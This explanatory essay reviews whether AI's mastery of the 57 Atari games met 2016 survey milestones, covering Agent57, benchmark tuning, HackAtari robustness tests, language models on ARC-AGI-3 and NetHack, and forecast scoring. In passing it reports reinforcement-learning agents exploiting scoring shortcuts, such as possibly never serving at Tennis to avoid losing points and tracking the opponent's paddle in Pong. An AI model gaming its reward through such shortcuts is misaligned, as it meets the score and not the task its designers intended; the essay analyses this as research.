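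Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, in a similar way. Codex's first Breakout program scored 99 points after 16,303 steps, compared with 30.5 for the tester. A later version scored 387, and the final one reached the maximum of 864.

How much play these results took depends on how many frames make up a step, which is not clear for either project's single-game results.

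| Result | Steps | Play at one frame per step | Play at four frames per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, +18 points | 25,312 | 7 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Breakout, 99 points | 16,303 | 4½ minutes | 18 minutes |
| Breakout, 387 points | 43,303 | 12 minutes | 48 minutes |

The program scored its 99 points at Breakout within twenty minutes either way, which is about 338% on the human-normalized scale. So an AI has beaten the tester, and presumably most novices, at one Atari game within the time limit. But the program read the console's memory instead of the screen. Weng had also tried a simpler instruction on Breakout first, with mediocre results, so he developed some of the method on the same game.

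Weng then ran the procedure on all 57 games without human guidance, three times with the screen as input and three times with memory as input. In these runs each step was a single frame, so a million steps took about 4.6 hours of play. After that much play, the programs that used the screen had a median human-normalized score of 32%.

A median can be compared directly with the milestone because half of the games are at or above it. Codex's programs would have beaten novices on half of the games if those novices scored below 32%, but only after 14 times the permitted play. This result may understate what the method can do in twenty minutes, because Weng gave each run up to 20 million frames and told Codex not to stop early, so it had little reason to use the first 72,000 efficiently.

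### What counts as game-specific knowledge?

The milestone excludes game-specific knowledge. The system described in *Mind-Studio* (2026) plainly violates this condition because it receives the coordinates of the maze walls in Montezuma's Revenge. The written game rules in *AtariBench* and the labeled objects in *Code to Control* probably violate it too, though a human novice might well learn the rules from the game's manual.

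It is less clear whether practice on other games should count toward the limit. The single model in *Mixture-of-World Models* learns from all 26 games, which adds up to about 48 hours of play if each game gets its full allowance. If all of that play counted, the model would reach the limit within the first few minutes. Applying the limit to each game separately fits the milestone's purpose better, because people arrive with years of experience of other games and of the physical world. Lake and colleagues suspected that even the tester had played some of the Atari games before.

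Text and video are the hardest cases. It is general knowledge that balls bounce and keys open doors, but knowing that the first key in Montezuma's Revenge lies beyond a ladder and an enemy is specific to that game, wherever the player learned it. A language model trained on much of the internet has probably learned both kinds of knowledge, and it is hard to tell which kind produced a good Breakout program. On a strict reading, this rules out today's language models for famous games. A more lenient judge would say that the rule targets help that researchers build in for the test, and that a general-purpose model nobody prepared for Atari should qualify.

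The strict reading fits the words better. It also allows a fair test of language models, using games that few people have written about. The Atari 2600 has several hundred to choose from.

### Montezuma's Revenge in half an hour

The forecasting website Metaculus has a related question about one very hard game. *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) asks when an AI will learn the game in less than 30 minutes, which is 108,000 frames or 27,000 decisions. The question opened on 31 January 2021 and is due to close on 1 January 2035. In November 2025, the 62 forecasters' combined estimate was 29 April 2026.

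That date has passed, and the program-writing results are still far below the tester's score of 4,753. In one of Weng's runs, Codex found a route worth 400 points. The route was a fixed list of 86 movements, which the program carried out without reacting to what was on the screen. Weng regards it as a limit of the method, not a general way to play the game. The title of the Metaculus question doesn't specify what score or how many rooms would count as playing, but 400 points from a memorized route would be a very low standard.

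Even a clear success at this game would be weak evidence about the twenty-minute milestone, because a system built to explore one game might be useless at the others.

### The verdicts of 2023 and the position now

In a 2023 analysis for Rethink Priorities, a research organization, Levermore marked the twenty-minute milestone as not met, and Alexander did the same later that year. Neither gave a reason in his article, but the verdict was reasonable, because both were looking for a public success and the standard test of quick learning at the time gave agents almost two hours per game.

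The verdict on this milestone did not affect the forecasters' accuracy score, unlike the verdict on Agent57. The median respondent in 2016 gave the milestone an even chance of being met within five years, so Levermore counted the forecast as 50%. That gives a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the milestone was met.

Judged by what has been publicly achieved, the verdict still stands at the end of 2026. The survey's own test is whether a leading lab could succeed within a year if it tried, and the answer depends on what the AI may know beforehand. An agent that starts with no prior knowledge probably could not beat people who had practiced for the same twenty minutes. The best Atari 100k agents only approach the tester's level even with 5.6 times as much play, and nothing suggests that a year of tuning would make up that difference on 29 games.

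The case for "feasible" is much stronger if a general-purpose language model qualifies. Weng's experiment was a spare-time project using a standard coding agent, and it reached nearly a third of the tester's level on half of the games with no effort to limit the amount of play. A lab with a year, a stronger model and a reason to use fewer frames could probably do much better, and it would only have to beat novices. If such a model counts, the milestone is more likely than not feasible already, though this estimate could change once someone measures how well novices play.

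## Were the winning methods fitted to the 57 games?

The winning methods were partly fitted to the 57 games. Researchers chose methods and settings based on results from the same games they reported scores on, and DeepMind designed Agent57 to fix a short list of known failures. But Agent57 had to learn every game with the same settings, its new parts address difficulties that are common outside Atari, and it probably did not win by memorizing moves. It is much less certain how well the same methods would do on Atari games their designers had never studied.

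### The case for general learning

Game-specific tricks would help little on Atari57. Most of the games were chosen at random, and commercial designers made them for human players decades before these agents existed. Agent57 had to learn each game with the same algorithm and settings. A trick for one game would help with only that game and might hurt performance on others, because it would apply to all 57.

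An agent also can't reach the all-games milestone through a high average earned on easy games. MuZero scored 27,469% at Beam Rider, which alone added about 480 points to its mean over the 57 games, but at Venture it did no better than random play. Under the all-games milestone, the Beam Rider score counts no more than 101% would, and MuZero fails because of Venture. To pass, an agent has to cope with shooting games, mazes, sports, long searches for a first reward and penalties that arrive only at the end, so fitting a method to a few convenient games would not be enough.

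### The case for benchmark engineering

Even an agent that learns each game from scratch can depend heavily on its designers' knowledge of that game. In 2012, Bellemare and colleagues warned about "method overfitting", in which researchers adapt a method to the problems they test it on. To guard against this, Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on one set of games and tested them on another.

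Many researchers did not keep tuning games separate from test games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, by Machado, Bellemare and others, reports that some teams chose settings based on results across the whole suite, and that some even chose them separately for each game. Castro, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped develop BBF, writes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) that the split has since become less common.

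Luck alone can make such results misleading. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions of an agent, whose scores differ only by chance. On average, the best of the 20 will look about 1.9 standard deviations better than a typical one, and none of that advantage will carry over to new games. Real versions also differ in how well they suit the test games, and only some of that advantage will carry over.

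The final search over settings for Agent57 itself was small. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues list four values for the number of recent playthroughs that the bandit (the part that picks a style of play) uses, and three for how often it picks at random, which makes at most 12 combinations. They do not name the games they used to compare these combinations. Most of the other settings came from NGU, Agent57's predecessor, and so reflect choices researchers had made over years of work on the same games.

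The more serious charge is that researchers designed their methods around these particular games. The games had been public for eight years, and they knew which ones defeated the best agents. Much of the work also came from one company. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) found 17 algorithms with full Atari57 results on a website that tracks such scores, and only one came from a group outside Google and DeepMind. The same company could therefore study its agents' failures, design a remedy and test it on the same games.

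### Which part of Agent57 rescued which game

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested their changes with ablations, experiments that retrain the agent without one component. They ran these on ten games they called the "challenging set". The table compares each version's average score with the human tester's.

| Version | Games below the tester's score, out of ten |
|---|---|
| R2D2 with a longer training window | Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Skiing |
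| R2D2 with the bandit | Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye |
| NGU with separate networks | Private Eye, Skiing |
| NGU with the bandit | Freeway, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Surround |
| Agent57 with the shorter window | None |
| Agent57 | None |

The bandit raised the score at Skiing above the human tester's, and the separate networks for points and novelty did the same at Surround. The novelty bonus, which Agent57 inherited from NGU, accounts for the success at Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye. Some of these results are noisy. For example, NGU with separate networks fell about 5,600 points short of the tester's score at Private Eye, but the reported spread between its runs was over 26,000 points.

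The longer training window mattered less than the team suggested when they wrote that every improvement was needed for a consistent 100%. It raised R2D2's score on Solaris from 6,566 to 52,501, above the tester's 12,327. But Agent57 scored 17,254 on Solaris with the shorter window, so judged by average scores, it would have beaten the tester at all ten games without the longer one.

The results for R2D2 with the bandit are the clearest sign of what DeepMind was aiming for. It beat the tester on 54 of the 57 games, and its mean and median scores were both higher than Agent57's, with a median of 2,358% compared with 1,933%. With Agent57, DeepMind accepted lower averages to win the remaining three games, as one would expect if it was working toward "all 57".

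That is engineering toward a target, but the remedies weren't necessarily narrow, because many tasks have rewards that arrive late or that an agent has to search for. The separate networks probably also helped outside the ten games. NGU scored −3.2 at Ice Hockey, below the tester's 0.9, and Agent57 scored 63.6. The team gives the same explanation as for Surround, that an exploratory policy tends to wander around the rink, while a policy trained to score points has to shoot. Agent57 also raised the score at Robotank from 11.6 to 127.3. These gains are only modest evidence that the changes had general value, because the team could see the results on all 57 games while it worked.

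### Difficulty and generality

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, asked whether learning methods had become less general as their scores rose. They borrowed a technique from educational testing, in which a good question separates strong students from weak ones. Each game was a question, each learning method was a student, and a score at or above the tester's was a correct answer. In their model, the chance of success is

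1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the method's ability, b is the game's difficulty, and a is the game's discrimination, which controls how sharply the chance rises with ability. A method whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If a is 2, a method that is one unit more able has an 88% chance. None of these values is known at the start, so the computer begins with guessed abilities, fits the games to them, fits the abilities to the games, and repeats.

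The two researchers collected results for about 40 methods on 49 games. Every method beat the tester at Krull and failed at seven games, including Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Those eight games could not separate the methods, so the researchers excluded them. Of the other 41, 37 had positive discrimination. On the remaining four, weaker methods tended to do better than stronger ones.

Tennis is one of the four. With its fitted difficulty of 8.22 and discrimination of −0.13, a method with an ability of −2 has a 79% chance of beating the tester, while a method with an ability of +2 has only a 69% chance. This is probably because an agent can avoid losing points by never serving. It then ends with 0, which beats the tester's −8.3 and comes to 154% on the human-normalized scale. MuZero scored exactly 0 at Tennis, so one of its 51 wins over the tester may have come from never serving.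 Agent57 clearly did play, since it scored 23.8, just short of the best agents' 24.

To measure generality, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo grouped the games by difficulty. A general method should succeed at nearly everything up to some level and fail beyond it, while a specialist has successes and failures at the same level. They defined

generality = 1 / (sum of the variances of the method's results within each difficulty group)

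so a method with consistent results in every group gets a high value. In practice, they used the steepness of each method's drop from success to failure as a stand-in. Its correlation with ability was −0.16. They found a similar value, −0.03, for a video game competition whose organizers keep the test games hidden to prevent tailoring. They concluded that progress had not come from a significant loss of generality.

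The result is only weak evidence against specialization. With about 40 methods, a 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.45 to 0.16, so a moderate loss is still possible. Many of the methods were variants of DQN, and the study came before Agent57. The result also provides no evidence about the seven games that no method could play, and DeepMind's later work concentrated on games of that kind.

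### Five games that predict 57

Aitchison and colleagues wanted a test that needed less computing, and found that most of the 57 games add little information about an algorithm's median score. They collected scores for 62 algorithms, each tested on at least 40 of the games. They replaced every human-normalized score s with log₁₀(1 + s), counting negative scores as zero, so that a few enormous scores would not dominate. Then they tried every group of five games to find the one whose weighted sum of scores best predicted an algorithm's median. They judged each group by cross-validation, fitting the weights on nine-tenths of the algorithms and testing them on the rest, then repeating this until every algorithm had been in the test set.

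| Games used | Variation in the median explained | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Name This Game alone | 86% | 27% |
| Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix, Q*bert | 98% | 10% |
| The seven games of DeepMind's 2013 paper | 76% | 39% |

For Agent57, the five games predict a median of 1,817%, which is 8% below the figure in their data.

The 10% error is probably somewhat optimistic. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five games from the 56 that had enough data, so luck may partly explain why the winning group did so well. When Aitchison and colleagues tested the five games on a paper outside their dataset, the errors for its four algorithms ranged from 13% to 26%. But the predictions were all too low by similar amounts, so the algorithms' predicted ranking was still almost correct.

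Scores on most of the games rise and fall together. The closest pair is Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, which have very similar rules, so researchers learn little when an agent that has mastered one also masters the other. The correlation could come from a general ability to learn, but part of it may come from more training. Training runs grew more than a thousandfold between DQN and Agent57, and an algorithm that plays far more will tend to score higher on almost every game.

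Scores on the five games are poor predictors of scores on games where rewards are hard to find, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Skiing scores correlate negatively with scores on several other games, including Frostbite (−0.55). In Skiing, an agent can easily learn to race downhill and ignore the penalties for missed gates, which is a bad strategy overall. The median therefore measures something most of the games share, while winning at all 57 depends on a handful of games that call for other skills. Agent57's advance was in that handful, so it does not look like a by-product of higher scores elsewhere.

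### Memorized moves

The Atari 2600 has no source of randomness, and ALE originally had none either, so the same moves from the same starting point always produced the same game. An agent could earn a high score by memorizing a list of joystick movements without reacting to the screen, which would be a clear case of fitting to the benchmark. To discourage this, Mnih's team had DQN do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, at the start of each game.

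Machado's team proposed a stronger safeguard called sticky actions, the random repeats that DeepMind later used to check MEME. Toromanoff and colleagues set the chance of a repeat at 25%. At that rate, a memorized sequence with 20 changes of movement would run exactly on time in only 0.3% of attempts (0.75^20), but a player who watches the screen can correct for the delays.

According to Toromanoff and colleagues, sticky actions drastically changed the results of an algorithm that exploited the fixed sequence of events but did not hurt DQN. *Dopamine* (2018) reports that sticky actions usually lowered scores, though Rainbow's seemed to improve at Space Invaders. Rainbow still outperformed DQN with them.

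Agent57 and MEME are unlikely to have succeeded by memorizing sequences of actions. DeepMind tested Agent57 without sticky actions, which leaves some room for doubt, but the test did include the random wait at the start, and the agent also took a random action 1% of the time. At 15 decisions a second, that is a random action about every seven seconds, so a memorized sequence would soon stop matching the state of the game. MEME's results also held up with sticky actions.

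### Other test conditions

Less obvious choices can also change a score. Some researchers end a training game whenever the agent loses a life, while others wait until the whole game is over. Castro trained DQN both ways and found that the choice could make a large difference. Two common software libraries end the game at each lost life by default and two others do not, so researchers may differ on this without having chosen to. Castro also found large effects from changing how many frames the agent sees at once and from removing joystick positions that do nothing in a particular game.

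Tuning can reverse a comparison. Kaiser's team reported that SimPLe outperformed Rainbow on Atari 100k, but another group then tuned Rainbow for this short test and found it significantly stronger than SimPLe. Aitchison and colleagues also found that Rainbow's results varied between sources. Its median was 223% in their dataset but 147% in the outside paper they checked, probably because of differences in code and test conditions.

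A gap of that size would outweigh many of the improvements researchers have announced. It matters much less for most of Agent57's wins, because the agent scored more than ten times the tester's level on over half the games. On Skiing, where its margin was about 1%, any of these choices could have changed the result.

### Should researchers stop chasing scores?

In his paper, Castro argues against treating higher scores as the goal. He compared DQN with Rainbow on several subsets of Atari games and found that which one ranked higher could depend on the subset. He argues that an average over games is therefore weak evidence of which method is better in general. He wants researchers to tune on one group of games and test on another, report results game by game, and explain why a method works. He also points out that most or all successful uses of reinforcement learning outside research have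 needed a team of experts, which suggests that methods do not transfer easily from the benchmark.

He still wants to keep ALE for studying how agents learn, because researchers know the games well and the games' designers had no stake in the experiments. Many researchers regard ALE as saturated because further gains are hard to get, and he agrees that it may have outlived its usefulness if the only aim is to play Atari well. Some people say that language models have made video games irrelevant, and he replies that language models themselves grew out of decades of research with other aims.

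Others see more value in the scores. When they published Agent57, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues wrote that its success did not end Atari research, since agents could still score much higher. Aitchison and colleagues accept the median as a useful summary and want to estimate it with less computation. They suggest tuning on Assault, Ms. Pac-Man and Yars' Revenge and testing on their five games, which would restore a form of the split that Bellemare's team had wanted. Castro objects that such subsets still focus on performance. Kapturowski and colleagues worry that Atari 100k allows agents so little play that it encourages researchers to focus on games where exploration is easy.

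Castro is persuasive about rankings, and his evidence supports the charge that the field tuned its methods on the games used to test them. His evidence is weaker against the claim that Agent57 beat the human tester on 57 games, because that claim compares an agent with a fixed score on each game and doesn't depend on an average or on how two algorithms rank.

### Games outside the 57

The best test of how closely the methods fit the 57 games would be to try them on new ones. DeepMind's 2013 version of DQN had learned seven games, and two years later DQN outperformed earlier learning methods on 43 of 49, which a method suited only to the first seven could not have done. This was only a partial test, because the team had two years to revise DQN and could see its results on the new games before publishing.

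Atari57 leaves out at least one game from the original random draw, Journey Escape. When Bellemare and colleagues tested their methods on it in 2012, doing nothing scored better than any of the learning methods. Later researchers may have had a good reason to drop the game, but its absence makes the remaining games a slightly easier sample than the original draw.

A lab could run a clean test with a finished agent such as MEME. It would draw 20 games at random from the 68 or so eligible ones that Bellemare's team did not draw or use for tuning, and pay professional testers to set new baselines. It would have to run the agent once and change nothing afterwards. If MEME would fail at about a tenth of the unused games (seven of the 68), as NGU did on the 57, the test would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one failure.

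## Does the skill carry over to altered games and new tasks?

Agents trained on Atari games usually lose much of their skill when a game changes slightly, even if the change makes the game easier. They also can't play games they haven't trained on, although language models learned to play some unfamiliar games very well during 2026. The learning methods have carried over better than the agents, and engineers have used several of these methods on problems unrelated to games.

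People call three different abilities "general". An agent that has mastered Breakout may or may not still play well if the bat sits a few pixels higher, or be able to play Pong without training on it. The algorithm that produced the agent may or may not be able to learn other tasks, such as steering a balloon. Agent57's result is evidence only of this third ability, and only within one kind of task, since it showed that one method could learn 57 games for the same console.

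### Changing the game after training

In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues at Vicarious, an AI company, trained an A3C agent on Breakout and then altered the game, for example by moving the bat up slightly or adding a wall in the middle. The agent lost most of its score. Vicarious's own system, which learned how objects affect one another, did much better. But it received a list of objects instead of the raw screen, which made its task easier.

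Many Atari cartridges include alternative modes and difficulty settings made by the games' own designers, which might, for example, add more traffic to Freeway. In 2018 Jesse Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN in a game's default mode and tested it in the others, where it did poorly. Two standard remedies for overfitting, switching off random parts of the network during training and penalizing large weights, helped somewhat.

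If an agent scores lower in a harder mode, the result is ambiguous, because people might do worse too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) therefore focuses on changes that should make a game easier or leave it about as hard. It uses HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari overwrites values in the console's memory while the game runs.

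| Game | Change |
|---|---|
| Freeway | All the cars stand still |
| Frostbite | The ice floes line up and stop moving |
| Kangaroo | The monkeys and coconuts that can kill the player are gone |
| Pong | The opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels toward the agent |
| Space Invaders | The shields sit one or three pixels further right |

The change to Pong shows how an agent can play well for the wrong reason. The program that controls the opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is nearly always a good guide to the ball's height. An agent can learn to watch the opponent's paddle and still return every ball, and earlier work by Quentin Delfosse and colleagues found that agents do this. The shortcut becomes visible only when the opponent stops following the ball. Scores in the normal game don't reveal it, and neither do the usual diagrams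 of which parts of the screen affect an agent's choices, because those highlight the ball and both paddles.

Blüml and colleagues tested DQN and several related methods, as well as PPO and IMPALA. The agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games, with sticky actions, but not on the variations. Across 17 games and about 30 variations, every agent's score fell significantly.

IMPALA did best among the agents that work from the raw screen. Its average on the altered games was still above the tester baseline, even though it lost more than half of its score on 10 of the 15 games that the team examined most closely. Both results are possible because IMPALA started so high. An agent at 500% on the human-normalized scale that loses 60% of its score still has 200%, so it can lose most of its skill and remain superhuman at the altered game.

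The team recruited about 130 people online to play the same 15 games. Each person practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 more minutes as a test, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. People's scores rose sharply on 11 games and clearly on two more. Scores fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the change adds police cars that never stop chasing the player, and fell more on Ms. Pac-Man, which got a new maze. Even on Ms. Pac-Man, people's scores fell much less than the agents' did.

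This comparison slightly favors people. They always played the altered version last, after up to half an hour of practice, so some of their improvement may have come from experience with the game. They could also keep learning during the final 15 minutes, while the agents' networks were fixed. An agent that kept training would presumably have recovered some of its score. But neither point explains why an agent that can cross a busy road in Freeway does worse when the traffic stops.

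An earlier paper, *HackAtari* (2024), trained PPO and C51 (a relative of DQN) from scratch on altered versions of Boxing, Freeway and Pong, and the agents mastered them. The methods can therefore learn the altered games, but networks trained on the original games do not carry over to them.

Giving agents the objects on the screen and their positions solves part of this. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents of this kind. Color changes hardly affected them, but most gameplay changes still affected them substantially. The most robust of these agents, which choose moves with decision trees (chains of simple yes-or-no tests), lost about 20% of their performance overall.

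None of these experiments included Agent57, but it would probably lose points too. Its memory and exploratory policies might help it recover from an unexpected situation, but it trained on one unchanging version of each game, so nothing in its training discouraged shortcuts like the one in Pong. The evidence supports the title of the paper by Blüml's team only in the narrow sense given in a footnote, which defines "intelligence" as the ability to adapt to simplified tasks.

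### Playing a game for the first time

Agent57 can't usefully play an unfamiliar game, because each of its networks has trained on only one game. MIT Technology Review noted at the time that people often missed this. It compared Agent57 with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which also had to train separately for each game.

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University (NYU), and his colleagues argued in a 2026 paper that AI in general still fails at unfamiliar games. Their argument, described in NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* and Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, covers three kinds of system. Reinforcement learning agents become expert only in the situations they trained on. Programs that plan ahead, like those for chess, adapt more easily, but they need a fast and accurate simulator of the game, which most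 modern video games can't provide. Language models are trained mostly on text, and little of their training involves acting in a game and seeing what happens. Togelius's team says that when language models do well at a famous game, it is often because someone has built software to read the game's state, store memories and carry out moves.

The team concluded that when language models play a game they have not seen before, "the result is almost certain failure". Togelius had tested such models on a game-playing benchmark that his group had maintained for seven years. He said in an NYU interview, *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, that all of them failed.

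His team proposed that an AI should have to play and win the top 100 games on Steam (a large online game store) or Apple's App Store, without earlier training on any of them, in about the time a person would need. For a skilled player, that might be tens of hours per game. This test is far broader than Atari57. Many of the games are three-dimensional or open-ended, and some have no score that an agent could learn from.

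The claim of almost certain failure is out of date for at least one kind of game. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence, launched ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 abstract puzzle games. Players get no instructions and must work out the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* reported soon afterwards that no model from a major lab had reached 1%, while many people had scored 100%.

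By September a model had almost completed ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on unpublished games with the standard harness, the software that connects it to the game, and 99.9% with a "provider adapter". With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. With the adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) and ARC Prize's *Results* show the same gap for later models.

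| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The adapter contains nothing about the games. It lets the model keep track of its earlier reasoning, as a person playing the same puzzle would. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, therefore goes too far in crediting the higher score to the adapter. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people.

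The harness can't account for most of the improvement either. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history had tripled the score of its earlier model, GPT-5.6. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78%. Even if that score came from the standard harness, tripling it gives only about 23%, far below GPT-6 Astra's score two months later.

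ARC Prize also measured how much experience the model needed, which is more relevant to the twenty-minute milestone than a final score. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the human baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Constantin reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after launch, so the exact efficiency figures may have changed, but the two main scores did not.

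The model did this by writing down the rules as it discovered them. In one game it recorded the length of each moving part, the current rotation and the coordinates of every control, in a shorthand it invented, and then planned several moves ahead. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a smaller system, built on an open model, that works in a similar way. Its agents test guesses about a game with short bursts of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard while running on a single graphics card for nine hours, and its network was not trained on the test games. Both systems learn a game by taking notes, without changing the network, whereas Atari agents learn by gradually adjusting a network over millions of frames.

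ARC-AGI-3 is much narrower than the test that Togelius proposed. Its games wait for the player to move, always respond to the same action in the same way, and have a definite goal. ARC Prize says that they lack the complexity of the real world and that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, calls the system impressive but says the key question is how robustly it can model a new game. Language models still play Atari games badly when they have to react to each moment themselves, which suggests that it matters a good deal that ARC-AGI-3's games wait for the player.

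Longer games give mixed evidence. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, in 37,140 turns on its third attempt. The model wrote its own harness, so the win did not depend on people building elaborate support for it. But NetHack is decades old, people have written about it extensively, and the model could consult its source code. Models did worse at Slay the Spire, a card game that is also well known. Fujiwara (2026), in the Japanese games magazine AUTOMATON, describes a study in which models including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 played it at the highest difficulty and struggled badly in the second half, partly because they played too safely. If the newest models struggle with a long game they have read about, they would probably fail at some of the top 100 unfamiliar ones.

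*Language and Thought* (2025) argued that an AI able to learn almost any existing video game to a human standard, with a human amount of practice, would be a good candidate for strong general reasoning. It conceded that its own claim would be false if such systems appeared. The 2026 results meet this condition for short, turn-based puzzles, but no AI appears to have met it across nearly the whole range of existing games.

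There is now good evidence that AI can learn unfamiliar games of one type as quickly as people do. But the systems that did this were large language models, which had learned from huge amounts of text and other data before they played the games, so we can infer little from them about whether Agent57 or similar agents were general in this sense.

### The same methods on other problems

The best evidence that a learning method can work far beyond Atari is DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. Much like SimPLe, it learns a model of its surroundings and improves its behavior by training on sequences that the model generates. Hafner's team used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional worlds, and reported that DreamerV3 outperformed methods specialized for each area.

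One obstacle to using the same settings everywhere is that rewards come in very different sizes. Where DQN reduced every reward to +1 or −1, DreamerV3 compresses numbers:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(1 + |x|)

A reward of 10 becomes about 2.4 and a reward of 10,000 becomes about 9.2. The larger reward still counts for more, but the network no longer processes numbers that differ by a factor of a thousand.

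DreamerV3 also learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without recordings of human play to copy. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make tools, dig for stone and iron, smelt the iron and make a better pickaxe, so random play is very unlikely to succeed. Montezuma's Revenge was hard for the same reason, but Minecraft is much larger and its world is different every time.

DreamerV3 used the same settings for every task, so the team could not adjust the method to suit each one. This makes the results stronger evidence that the method is general than a list of separate successes would be. But they don't show that a trained agent's skill carries over to new tasks. DreamerV3 trains a new network for each task, as Agent57 does, and an agent that has learned Minecraft can't play Pong. All of the tasks were also simulations, where mistakes do little harm and a program can practice for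 as long as its owners will pay.

Some methods developed on Atari games have been used outside simulation. In 2020 Marc Bellemare, who had led the work on ALE, published a controller for high-altitude balloons with colleagues including Castro and Machado. The balloons belonged to Loon, which used them to provide internet access, and they could steer only by rising or sinking into winds that blew the right way. The controller used a descendant of DQN that estimates the whole range of rewards an action might bring, not just the average. In a 39-day experiment over the Pacific Ocean, it kept balloons near their targets better than Loon's previous system.

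DeepMind adapted its game-playing agent MuZero to choose compression settings for YouTube videos, and reported in 2022 that this cut the amount of data by 4% on average at similar quality. MuZero's designers had worked on chess, shogi and Go as well as Atari, so the result can be credited only partly to the work on Atari.

PPO has probably had the widest influence. OpenAI introduced it in 2017 with tests on simulated robots and Atari games, and later used it to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, to give answers that people preferred. Popular Science describes reinforcement learning as a key part of how companies train chatbots. Agents trained with PPO were among those that did so badly on the altered games, so an algorithm can be useful on a wide range of problems even though each agent it produces is fragile.

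These cases show that methods tested on Atari can work elsewhere, but they don't show how often. Companies publish their successes, and nobody has counted the abandoned attempts to use Atari methods. The balloon team included some of the most experienced researchers in the field, and they had to find ways to train on imperfect wind data before the controller worked. That fits Castro's observation that successful uses outside research have needed a team of experts. DreamerV3 is an attempt to remove this need, and its results suggest real progress, at least in simulation.

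### Did the milestone promise any of this?

A defender of the all-games milestone can reply that it was about learning, so failures on altered or unfamiliar games are irrelevant. The wording supports this, since the milestone only requires playing Atari games. The 2019 version requires learning from scratch, so on a strict reading, an agent that carried over skill from one game to the next would even break the rules.

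In a separate item on transfer in the 2016 survey, researchers predicted when AI would match a novice at a random computer game after training on others. They expected this to take longer than the all-games milestone, which suggests that they did not expect a system that mastered Atari to have this ability too. Blüml and colleagues similarly distinguish between an algorithm that can learn many tasks and a trained agent that can handle changes to its task. They accept that Agent57 reached superhuman scores on all the games, and object only to the idea that human-level scores imply human-like reasoning.

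That objection weakens some of the claims people made about the Atari results at the time. Mnih and colleagues wrote in the 2015 DQN paper that agents facing a difficult task must learn to "generalize past experience to new situations". DQN did this only in a limited sense, by choosing sensible actions on screens that differed a little from those in its training. Anyone who cites the Atari results as evidence that machines could soon adapt as people do is relying on a broader sense of generalization, and can't answer the HackAtari results by pointing out that the survey item required less.

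## Did the Atari result help to predict other advances in AI?

The Atari result gave forecasters little help in predicting other advances. It came about five years earlier than researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected, but AI then reached several of the survey's similar game milestones late or not at all. It also reached milestones in mathematics that the researchers had expected to take more than 30 years. Studies that scored the whole survey suggest the researchers were roughly right about how many milestones AI would meet by early 2023, but much less accurate about which ones.

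### What could a forecaster conclude in April 2020?

Grace cared about the all-games milestone mainly because the same survey had asked about human-level research and the automation of all labor, and nobody could check those forecasts for decades. If the dates researchers predicted for Atari were too late, perhaps all their other dates were too late as well. But she advised waiting until a few more of the survey's forecasts could be checked before concluding much from this one.

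A rough calculation supports her. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the survey's dates are about right and that everything will take half as long as researchers thought. The averaged 2016 forecasts gave the all-games milestone roughly a 28% chance of being met by March 2020. If everything takes half as long, that chance becomes the one they gave for a date twice as far away, early 2024, which was about 45%. Success was therefore 1.6 times as likely on the second view, and the forecaster's confidence in it should rise from 50% to about 62%.

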